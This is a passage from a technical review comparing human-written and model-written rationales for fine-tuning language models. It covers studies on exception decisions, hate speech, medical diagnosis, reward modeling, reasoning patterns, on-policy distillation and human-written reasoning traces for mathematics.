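Training GPT-4o on explanations closed about twice as much of the gap as training it on labels, even with only 50 explained answers per scenario compared with 303 labels. After training on explanations, it nearly always bought the flour at $10.01, giving reasons such as "One cent is not going to break the bank". The researchers conclude that a model may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide.

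The GPT-4o figures cover different scenarios because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets under its usage policies. It accepted label sets for four scenarios and explanation sets for those four plus the flour. This difference can't account for the advantage of explanations. Even if the explanation-trained model had matched people perfectly on the flour, its average gap on the other four scenarios would have been 19.9 points (5 × 15.9 / 4), still well below the 29.3 for labels.

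The Gemini comparison is fairer because the model trained on all 303 participants and all ten scenarios both times, and it matched people more closely after training on labels. Its refusal rates differed significantly from people's in 20 of the 60 combinations after training on labels and in 32 after training on explanations. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also succeeded with labels alone. Fine-tuning on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should receive a kidney made models much better at predicting people's choices, and the models began to express indecision, which they had never done before.

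There's also a mathematical reason to doubt that GPT-4o needed the explanations for information. The researchers tested each model on the same six questions it had trained on, against the answers of the same participants. Suppose a share q of people refuse in one version, and the model gives "No" a probability of p and "Yes" the rest. Its average loss on the labels is:

L = −[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)]

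This is lowest when p = q, so with enough training on labels alone, the model should refuse as often as people did. GPT-4o had about 50 labels for each version but was still 29.3 points away. Perhaps the training was too weak to overcome the model's initial near-certainty, and a whole sentence in favour of buying the flour moved it further than the single word "Yes". In that case, the explanations mainly made training more effective, and more training on labels might have worked as well.

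### New scenarios

Explanations should be most useful in situations that the training examples don't cover, where a model can't copy people's answers. DiSorbo and colleagues tested this by giving each model trained on explanations the nine scenarios it hadn't trained on. The average gap between the model's answers and people's was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini, much smaller than before training. So 50 people's explanations of one kind of decision also brought GPT-4o's answers closer to people's on quite different decisions.

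The models might just have become more lenient about everything. To check, the researchers rearranged the six versions of each scenario in every possible order and compared the models' refusal rates with people's each time. The true order gave the closest match, so the models were responding to how serious each breach was. But they may already have been able to distinguish a breach involving a cent from a more serious one involving $15 before this training. Training could then have made them less strict in general, and the existing distinction would explain the differences between versions.

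Oddly, Gemini's explanation-trained models were closer to people on new scenarios (15.8) than on those they had trained on (21.9). Averaging may explain this. Nine Gemini models answered each new scenario, and the researchers seem to have averaged their refusal rates before comparing them with people's. If people refuse half the time, models that refuse 20% and 80% of the time are each 30 points off, but their average matches people's rate exactly.

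The researchers write that Gemini models trained on labels also generalized to new scenarios, but they give figures only for the models trained on explanations. Comparing the two would be a much better test of whether models learn something from reasons that they don't learn from decisions alone.

### How similar the explanations became

After fine-tuning, the models' explanations also looked more like people's. DiSorbo and colleagues measured this with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each scenario, they averaged the lists for people's explanations (h) and for the model's (m), then calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages:

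similarity = (h · m) / (|h| · |m|)

Before training, the models' explanations formed tight clusters far from people's explanations. With training, similarity rose in every scenario to between 0.99 and 1, where 1 means that the averages point in the same direction.

This shows that the typical explanation had moved towards the typical human one, but two different sets of texts can have the same average. If half of the participants mention the cost of the flour and half mention the birthday, a model that mentions both every time could have almost the same average, and the measure would not detect the loss of variety.

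It also can't separate reasoning from style. An untrained model usually explained a refusal, often in several careful sentences, while many participants explained a "yes" in a few casual words. Fine-tuning on the participants' answers changed the decision, length and tone at once, and any of these changes could raise the similarity.

### What the explanations could have done

The trained models gave their answer before their explanation, and DiSorbo and colleagues took the decision from the first word, so the explanations could only have helped through training. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models, which also answered first, did almost as well when trained on shuffled rationales as on intact ones. Nobody has tried shuffling the participants' explanations, so it's unclear how much the reasoning in them mattered.

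The researchers trained no model on model-written explanations, which is a more important omission for this debate. They could have shown GPT-4o each participant's decision, asked it for a reason, and trained a model on its answers. If that model did just as well, a company would need to collect people's decisions but not their explanations.

In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) used prompts to make a similar comparison on natural language inference. They asked GPT-4o to estimate how 100 people had split among the three labels, and gave it four people's labels with explanations written either by those people or by a model. The estimates were about equally good. They diverged from the real split by 0.187 with human explanations and 0.192 with model-written ones, compared with 0.265 when the prompt had neither labels nor explanations. Most of the useful human information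 may have been in the labels. But the researchers didn't train GPT-4o on the explanations, and judging whether one sentence implies another depends less on values than deciding whether to run a red light.

The exception study is also limited evidence about small students, since neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash is known to be small and newer models may not have the same fault. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on applying written policies and found that many made the opposite mistake. They applied an exception because a phrase seemed to match it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that they shouldn't. Such a model would need examples of when to refuse.

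### Why prompting may not be enough

In the exception study, chain-of-thought prompting did little to bring GPT-4o-mini's decisions closer to people's. When the model had to analyse the policy and the exception before deciding, the gap fell only from 45.3 points to 40.6.

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether human reasoning in the prompt helps models label the emotions or moral concerns expressed in short texts. The prompt included 5 or 15 example texts with the correct labels and reasoning written by an expert. Compared with labelled examples without reasoning, these didn't improve results on the moral texts. On the emotion texts, they produced a large improvement only for the smallest model.

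The researchers then scrambled the examples, pairing each text with the labels from another text and the reasoning from a third. This hardly affected the larger models. Their answers to the intact prompts were closer to their answers to the scrambled prompts than to the correct labels. The researchers call this a reasoning prior, meaning that the model identifies the kind of task from the examples and then reasons in its usual way, whatever the examples contain.

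The models' explanations were often hard to distinguish from good reasoning. Given intact prompts, two of the larger models wrote explanations that annotators judged reasonable at least 90% of the time, though the models routinely missed sarcasm. Training models to reason may not solve this either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning learned through reinforcement learning made models worse at predicting disagreement among annotators, while ordinary chain of thought helped some models.

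A large teacher model with a strong prior may pass on its own judgement in convincing prose. This is a good reason to use people's decisions when choosing or writing training examples, but it doesn't show that people must write the explanations too. Smaller models seem more responsive to what they are shown, so they are better candidates for learning human judgement but also more likely to pick up a teacher's mistakes.

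### Hate speech, medicine and moral judgement

The exception study had no comparison with model-written explanations, but *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on hate speech, using students with under a billion parameters. The students were trained to label a post as hateful or not and then explain the label. The human annotations identified the group under attack and what the post implied about it. GPT-3.5 wrote the model explanations, with or without the human annotations in its prompt. The table gives the label accuracy of two of the five students on the study's two datasets.

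| Student and dataset | Labels alone | Human annotations | Model-written | Model-written, guided by human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large, SBIC | 81.7% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Flan-T5-large, Implicit Hate | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-2-large, SBIC | 81.4% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| GPT-2-large, Implicit Hate | 73.3% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 80.1% |

Student models trained on GPT-3.5's rationales were more accurate than those trained on human annotations in all ten combinations of student and dataset. Adding human guidance raised accuracy further in seven of the ten.

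The human text in this comparison was very brief. For a joke about Anne Frank having been silent for decades, the annotations noted only that Jewish people were victims of a genocide, while GPT-3.5's rationales tried to explain what made the joke offensive. The students were also trained on four or eight model-written rationales for each post. The results therefore favour full explanations over short notes, but don't show how a person's full explanation would have performed. The success of the guided rationales suggests that even brief human notes contained something GPT-3.5 didn't reliably supply without them.

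Medicine offers better human reasoning because doctors publish detailed accounts of difficult cases. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, collected the reasons clinicians gave for their diagnoses in 13,092 case reports and used them to train student models with seven or eight billion parameters. A language model extracted the reasons as a list, and each student rewrote its own training lists as continuous prose so that a stronger model wouldn't add ideas.

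In one case, a patient who had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease developed psychosis. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B attributed the psychosis to the transplant. After training, it considered the anti-rejection drug, a return of Wilson disease and substance use, ruled each out as the clinicians had, and correctly diagnosed schizophrenia.

Training on clinicians' reasoning raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy across 897 test cases from 16.1% to 27.8%. MedReason-8B, a version of the same Llama model trained on model-written medical reasoning, scored 24.8%. With ten attempts, the clinician-trained version found the diagnosis in 47.9% of cases and MedReason-8B in 38.2%. The original Llama mentioned 45.1% of the clinicians' reasons. Training on clinicians' reasoning raised that share to 48.5%, while MedReason-8B mentioned only 40.7%.

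Human reasoning may not explain the clinician-trained student's better result, because that student was trained on the same kind of case reports as the test and MedReason-8B wasn't. The study also didn't train a student on the diagnoses alone. Its best small model was trained on both sources. MedReason-8B reached 30.3% on a single attempt after further training on the clinicians' reasons.

Contreras, Siegel and colleagues (2026) worked with 19 clinicians to build a dataset of intensive-care reasoning, described in *Teaching LLMs How ICU Physicians Approach Clinical Reasoning Through OMOP-Aligned Retrieval*. Models with 8 to 70 billion parameters did better on five clinical reasoning benchmarks after training on it. The study compared them with the same models before this training and with other open models, so it doesn't show how much the clinicians' explanations contributed.

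Results on moral judgement are mixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B to state a rule of thumb before giving a verdict. In one example, someone reminds a coworker to pay for damage to their car, and the rule is that if you crash into someone's car, you should pay for the repairs. They scored each verdict from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the human one. Adding the rule raised the score from 0.230 to 0.464 on one dataset but lowered it from 0.071 to 0.061 on the other.

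Naming only the moral principle involved, such as fairness, did at least as well as stating the rule on both datasets (0.464 and 0.314). The principle alone may have given the student most of what it could use from the human annotations. At test time, the student had to generate the principle or rule itself before giving a verdict, so a longer rationale also gave it more chances to make a mistake.

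### Using people's reasons to mark a model's own

Human explanations can also be useful even if the student model never learns to write them. Some researchers train models to choose the better of two responses and write a critique supporting the choice. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*) compared models' critiques with people's and found that flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a seven-billion-parameter model's.

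The researchers also tested whether strong models could recognise flawed critiques without human help. On 49 examples that the researchers had marked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time on its own and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a person's. GPT-5-mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but this is unusually direct evidence that people's reasons contain information that strong models don't supply on their own.

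Wang and colleagues used human critiques in reinforcement learning. The student wrote its own critiques and received a reward for choosing correctly, plus an extra reward if its main points matched those in a person's critique. Where no human critique existed, a second model predicted the extra reward. A seven-billion-parameter student trained this way was 0.4 to 3.2 points more accurate on each of the seven benchmarks than one rewarded only for correct choices.

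*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared this use of human critiques with imitation. It used 60,000 pairs of responses labelled with people's preferences, 12,000 of which also had human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
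| Rewards for matching human critiques (Wang and colleagues' method) | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Human critiques turned into marking criteria | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating human critiques made the four-billion-parameter student slightly worse than it had been without training. The best method used the human critiques to develop criteria for what a good critique should cover, then rewarded the student for meeting those criteria in its own words. When all of its attempts at a question failed, the student could also use the criteria to revise one.

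The imitation group trained on only the 12,000 examples with critiques, so it had less data than the students that learned from labels. A larger model also helped turn the critiques into criteria, so people weren't the only source of the extra information. But when the researchers kept all 60,000 labels and increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, accuracy rose, so the critiques helped beyond what the labels achieved alone.

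For a small student, this could be a better use of human explanations than supervised fine-tuning. The student can learn which considerations matter to people without having to predict unfamiliar wording token by token. The difficulty of predicting that wording was one of the main arguments for preferring model-written text.

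## The case that the pattern matters more than the author

An accountant checking whether two figures in an annual report agree follows the same few steps whatever the company. The third view is that a student model learning this job mainly needs to see those steps, whether a person or a model wrote the explanations, and that more examples or more careful ones add little once it has learned them. Someone who believes this would pay people to work out the steps and let a model write the explanations.

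Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) provide the main evidence in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*. They trained the same student model on human-written and model-written rationales for the same task, a comparison few studies have made.

### Patterned and adaptive tasks

Pang and colleagues make their claim only for what they call patterned tasks. Each item in such a task has its own content C (facts, names and numbers), but the reasoning pattern P, the order of steps that leads to the answer, is always the same:

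answer to item i = f(P, Cᵢ)

In a patterned task the same steps work for every item, while in an adaptive task the steps have to change with the item. Checking claims against a source, sorting texts by topic and extracting details from tables are patterned tasks. Competition mathematics, programming contests and planning are adaptive. The line isn't always clear, since the researchers count algebraic calculation as patterned but mathematical problem solving as adaptive.

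Their main task is deciding whether two figures in financial documents state the same fact. In an example from the 2024 annual report of the mining company BHP, a table lists 1,257,674 treasury shares in the 2024 column, and a paragraph elsewhere gives the group 1,257,674 treasury shares as at 30 June 2024. The researchers break the decision into four steps:

1. Find each figure in its passage.
2. Work out what each figure describes, including the quantity, the date and the company.
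3. Match different names for the same thing, such as "FY2024" and "as of June 2024".
4. Compare the two descriptions and decide whether they state the same fact.

The answer here is yes. It would be no if the paragraph had described the position a year earlier, even if the number were the same.

### Who wrote the rationales, and how many

The student model was Qwen3-8B. The researchers labelled 110,000 pairs of figures from the annual reports of Chinese companies. Eight professional annotators wrote rationales for 10,000 of the pairs, and two financial experts checked them.

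The student first learned to reproduce rationales and labels through supervised fine-tuning. It then trained on the 100,000 pairs without rationales, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, it wrote 16 attempts at each question and received a reward for each attempt that ended in the right answer.

The researchers mainly report F1, which combines precision (the share of the student's claimed matches that were real) with recall (the share of real matches that it found):

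F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 after both stages, for matching figures in annual reports and for a second task, classifying bank transactions.

| Rationales in the first stage | Matching figures | Classifying transactions |
|---|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning only) | 77.1 | – |
| 10,000 human-written | 83.2 | – |
| 1,000 human-written | 82.3 | 87.2 |
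| 1,000 human-written, a quarter made wrong | 82.6 | – |
| 1,000 raw teacher traces | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| 1,000 model-written, following the pattern | 83.6 | 87.9 |

Removing nine-tenths of the human-written rationales lowered the score by less than a point. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rewrite a quarter of the remaining rationales to reach the opposite, incorrect conclusion, and the score didn't fall. However, three-quarters of the rationales were still sound, and the student model went on to learn from 100,000 correct labels.

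The last two rows are the most useful here because the same teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, wrote both sets of rationales. The raw traces are its ordinary reasoning. The researchers produced the other set with a method they call PARO, in which the prompt sets out the reasoning steps and includes two human-written examples. The teacher didn't see the correct answer, so it couldn't simply write a justification for it. Training on the patterned rationales gave an F1 score 4.2 points higher than training on the raw traces, but only 1.3 points higher than training on the same number of human-written rationales. The pattern seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rationales.

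Length could account for some of the 4.2 points. The student could write at most 1,024 tokens, and a large reasoning model's raw traces are often longer. Pang and colleagues blame the traces' wordiness and noise.

The result also fits poorly with the familiarity hypothesis. Teacher and student belong to the same model family, so the raw traces should have been fairly familiar to the student, yet they produced worse results than human-written rationales. Nobody measured the traces' perplexity, so this evidence is only suggestive.

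The second task is to sort transactions into 62 categories. In one example, a technology company's account receives 10 million with the note "Structured deposit principal", and the correct category is non-operating income. The steps are to identify the type of account holder and the direction of the payment, pick out informative words and names, apply the rules of the category list, and choose a category. The student trained on 1,000 rationales and then on 40,000 labelled transactions. The results ranked in the same order as on the first task, with smaller gaps.

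Pang and colleagues also looked for tokens where a student's reasoning could have gone another way. They took the five most uncertain tokens in a response, tried three alternatives for each, and had the model finish the text ten times from every alternative. A token counted as a decision point if more than half of the continuations from one alternative ended in a different answer. For the student that had first trained on human-written rationales, these were often task-specific words such as "different" and "annual". For the one trained only by reinforcement learning, they were more often "but", "if" or "because". The comparison supports teaching the pattern, but it left out students trained on model-written rationales, so it can't show whether the author affects how well a student learns it.

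### What people still supplied

The PARO prompts contained rules as well as an order of steps. Under the rules for matching figures, the teacher must compare time, subject, scope and entity, and answer "no" if any of them differ. The rules for transactions link types of counterparty to types of category, such as a tax authority to the tax categories. Someone who understood the tasks had to write these rules. The researchers didn't test the steps, the rules and the two examples separately, so the rules may account for much of the prompts' effect.

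The number of rationales and their correctness also mattered a good deal before reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the student scored 59.4 with 10,000 human-written rationales and 49.1 with 1,000. Making a quarter of the rationales wrong lowered the score by about two more points. An organisation that stops at this stage, as many do, should therefore want more than 1,000 good examples. It might still prefer to have a model write them, because 10,000 patterned rationales would cost far less that way than from annotators. But Pang and colleagues give no score for the PARO student at this stage, so their study doesn't show whether patterned model text is as good as human text under fine-tuning alone.

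Reinforcement learning also accounts for most of the final performance. Without any rationales, it reached 77.1, so the best set of rationales added 6.5 points. That comparison is uncertain, because the researchers give the number of questions used to get the 77.1 as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another.

They leave adaptive tasks, in which each problem needs its own approach, to future work. This is a serious limitation because much of the evidence for model-written rationales comes from mathematics problems of this kind.

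### Why later training can narrow the gap

During supervised fine-tuning, every token of the author's text contributes to the loss, so a student trained on people's rationales and one trained on a model's move in different directions. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the text itself. Pang and colleagues use this reward:

reward = v − β · KL(student ‖ reference)

Here v is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the student as it was when the stage began, and β sets the term's weight. The original author's wording doesn't directly affect v, but it can still matter through the KL term and the kinds of attempt the student makes at first.

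Those first attempts have to succeed sometimes. If each has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This comes to 99.7% when p is 30%, 56% when p is 5% and only 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Students that start at 30% and 50% both get plenty of successes to learn from, so their scores can converge. A student that almost never finds a working approach has very little to learn from, so the first stage could determine its final score. On yes-or-no questions such as Pang and colleagues' main task, guesses often succeed, but rewarding lucky guesses doesn't specifically encourage good reasoning.

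Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, show how much a model's initial behavior can affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They trained two three-billion-parameter models on the arithmetic game Countdown. Both started out poor at the game, but after training Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

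The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did at least as well as Qwen. Examples that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, but placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%. When Chandra and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone on Countdown, training on correct solutions worked much better than training on incorrect ones. The models and training texts differed, but the two studies fit Pang and colleagues' finding that errors in rationales matter before reinforcement learning and much less after it.

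A student can also learn from batches of its own correct solutions, as in STaR. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a later version, in which a model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem. As in reinforcement learning, the student writes the solutions itself and a program checks them, so the method only works where a program can recognise a right answer.

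### When the student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation gives a student model feedback on every token, while a reward at the end of an attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu compares this to a chess coach who grades each of a beginner's own moves. Supervised fine-tuning is more like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

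The penalty on each token is the difference between two log probabilities:

penalty = log p(token | student) − log p(token | teacher)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log(50), or about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. In Lu's example, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

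On-policy distillation can take much less processor time than ordinary reinforcement learning. Lu cites results from the Qwen developers on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Starting from a student that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 hours. The student writes all of the text itself, so it never has to imitate unfamiliar wording. A person could mark that text too, but couldn't practically give a probability for every token, so models have a clear advantage as teachers for this method.

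In a variant called self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also sees a worked solution. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher solutions to different problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solutions and to 55.8% with the unrelated ones, which suggests that the student did not mainly learn the solutions' content. Unrelated physics solutions did much worse than mathematical ones and often led the student into endless repetition. The teacher still needed some example in this setting. When it saw only the problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 1.2%.

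Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that a teacher didn't need to see a solution if it used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the student didn't. Across five sets of competition problems, four-billion-parameter students whose teachers saw only the problem scored 15.2 points higher than those whose teachers also saw the solution. The gap was 8.6 points at eight billion parameters, and there was no clear difference at 1.7 billion. The advantage disappeared or reversed when the students also used thinking mode. Both studies suggest that a student can pick up a teacher's way of working without learning much from particular solutions, even on adaptive tasks. Neither study compared human-written solutions with model-written ones.

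But differences in the first stage don't always fade. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student by on-policy distillation, either directly or after fine-tuning it on 200,000 of the teacher's responses. The fine-tuned student stayed ahead throughout, probably in part because it had more training in total.

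Their comparison of two teachers with roughly equal scores avoids that problem. The student did better with the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own at the start, and this advantage lasted even after the other teacher's overlap had caught up. A poor match early in training can apparently do lasting harm, so the choice of source may still matter when a student later learns from its own attempts.

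### Keeping the words or keeping the steps

Experiments with damaged rationales seem to support the third view, but they point to two different explanations. The older experiments suggest that small students may not need a pattern at all. Wadhwa and colleagues, whose students performed well with shuffled rationales after the label, also shortened the rationales in that position from an average of 36 tokens to 15. They kept the tokens that most affected the label, according to a calculation on the model itself. GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 71.3% with these fragments and 70.9% with the full text.

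On QuaRel, a set of questions such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would throw a baseball faster, crowd workers also chose the important words. GPT-2 scored 59.1% without rationales, 67.1% with the workers' words and 71.3% with the automatically chosen ones. Words that merely resembled the label hardly helped. The chosen words gave no steps to follow, and these students apparently benefited from specific content, such as a link between "bodybuilder" and "strength". The findings weaken the case for paying people to write careful explanations of simple questions, but they don't show that the gains come from a pattern.

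The order of the text matters much more when a student has to reason before answering. When rationales came before the label, Wadhwa and colleagues' students did worse with 60% of the tokens hidden than when trained on labels alone. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning with a much larger student, Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it on 4,618 model-written traces of mathematical reasoning and damaged either the contents of the traces or the order of the steps. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

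| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Undamaged traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The researchers conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The claim about structure is well supported. Shuffling every step removed the whole benefit of training, although each step still read normally. Over 92% of that student's responses began with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The claim about content is too strong, because replacing every digit did more damage than anything else they tried, and shuffling a third of the steps was about as harmful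 as randomising 70% of the digits. A student can evidently tolerate many errors if enough of the text is sound. This is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' finding that training on wholly flawed solutions made their student worse than no training.

"Structure" here also means something looser than a fixed reasoning pattern. The problems need different methods, so the traces can't share one order of steps. But in all of them each step follows from the last, and they share habits such as checking and backtracking. A person or a model could write such traces. For the familiarity hypothesis, the shuffled traces are another sign that familiar-sounding sentences aren't enough.

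A student can also learn the form of an expert's reasoning and fill it with mistakes. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's explanations of medical exam questions. After training, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, measured by the most common of 64 answers to each question. But the share of reasoning steps that a model judge marked as factually wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. A clinician who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same order of error rates. Flawed reasoning can still lead to the right option on multiple-choice questions like these. The pattern alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the rationales, which matters if people are going to read them.

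For tasks with a fixed procedure, the third view leaves people a smaller but still necessary job, which is to work out the steps, write the rules and a few examples, and supply correct labels. It is less clear how far this applies to the judgements that motivate the case for human-written explanations. Someone could write steps for deciding whether to make an exception, such as identifying the rule, measuring the breach and weighing the reason for it, but those steps would not specify how much weight people give a one-cent overspend against a friend's birthday. When DiSorbo and colleagues had a model analyse the policy and the exception before deciding, its decisions moved only slightly closer to people's.

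## Whether people can write the reasoning that models learn from

In most direct comparisons so far, student models learned less from human-written rationales than from model-written ones. People may reason in ways that a language model can't easily copy, or the text they wrote may not have been a record of their reasoning. If the first explanation is right, paying for more human reasoning won't help, but if the second is right, people might produce better training text by recording their thoughts as they have them.

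The Game of 24 shows how much writing up can remove. A player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Given 3, 4, 6 and 10, someone might think (an invented example):

> Ten and six is sixteen, and four is twenty, and three... twenty-three, no. Three eights are twenty-four. Can I get eight out of the others? Ten minus six is four, plus the four. Yes.

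The same person's written solution would probably be:

> (10 − 6 + 4) × 3 = 24

This is correct and complete, but it leaves out the failed attempt and the idea of aiming for eight, which made the rest easy.

### What a written solution leaves out

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that such omissions are why models trained on written solutions struggle with hard problems. They describe how a solution comes about like this:

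q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

Here q is the question, the z's are the author's thoughts, the s's are the steps the author wrote down, and a is the answer. Training text usually leaves out the z's. This hardly matters for school algebra, because the steps in a textbook are roughly the ones that lead a person to the answer. But the steps written down for a competition problem may have little in common with the author's thoughts.

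Xiang and colleagues use the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one point of a finite set, in which no three points lie on a straight line. It turns clockwise about that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. The question is whether some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. It starts with a line that has about half of the points on each side, and readers see the reason for this choice only later, when they follow how the line moves. According to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried standard tools that didn't work, while the successful ones experimented with the geometry first.

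Supervised fine-tuning on this solution trains the student to produce the halving line straight after the question. The author could write that line only because they had already solved the problem. The student can memorise the line, but this doesn't help it find such a step in a new problem.

The argument can't fully explain why human-written text is weaker training material. It implies that people's solutions to school problems should work well, but two of the three student models that Chandra and colleagues trained on GSM8K learned far more from a teacher model's solutions than from human-written ones. Terse or unfamiliar wording seems a more likely cause of that gap.

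In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of omitting dead ends and backtracking from training data. They used Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with varying targets, and trained two versions of a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 problems. One was trained on only the best route to each target. The other was trained on full records of searches by 12 simple programs, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only about 57% of these records reached the target. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on search records solved 51.3% of the problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on clean solutions.

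This large difference favours the messy text, even though much of it ends in failure. Part of the advantage came at run time, because a model that has learned to search can try many combinations, while the other has to get every step right at the first attempt. The records were also complete because the programs logged each move, which people can't do with their own thoughts.

### Fifty problems and four versions

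People can still try to write down more of what they thought. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, a study led by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They tested whether a few dozen examples could turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, meaning one that explores, checks and corrects itself at length before answering. The model they trained was Qwen2.5-32B, which is several times larger than the small models this report mainly covers.

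The volunteers were former competition problem solvers who had become students, professors and engineers. They solved 50 problems from an online mathematics forum, such as finding all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The team then revised the solutions three times:

1. In the first version, the volunteers documented their thinking in great detail. The researchers told them not to imitate the style of reasoning models.
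2. The second version divided each solution into phases under headings such as "Let's restate the problem", "But wait..." (for a mistake or obstacle) and "Let's try another approach".
3. The third added a section on special or simplified cases, a method the team borrowed from teaching and called "going back to the first grade".
4. The fourth rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them.

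For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on solutions to the same 50 problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. The test was 256 recent competition problems with numerical answers, and each student attempted every problem 64 times. The first measure, pass@1, is the average share of attempts that were right:

pass@1 = (1/256) · Σ (right attempts at problem i) / 64

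The second, maj@64, is the share of problems on which the most common of the 64 answers was right. If a student gives the right answer ten times and no wrong answer more than five times, the problem scores 10/64 under pass@1 but 1 under maj@64.

| Training text | Solutions | Average tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human-written, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
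| Human-written, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human-written, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw QwQ's solutions | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary model's solutions | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ's solutions | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ's solutions, shorter ones | 50 | 2,421 | 19.7% | 27.0% |
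| QwQ's solutions, without phrases such as "but wait" | 50 | 3,279 | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| QwQ's solutions with wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| No training, 20 of QwQ's solutions in the prompt | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| No training, 72-billion-parameter ordinary model | – | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

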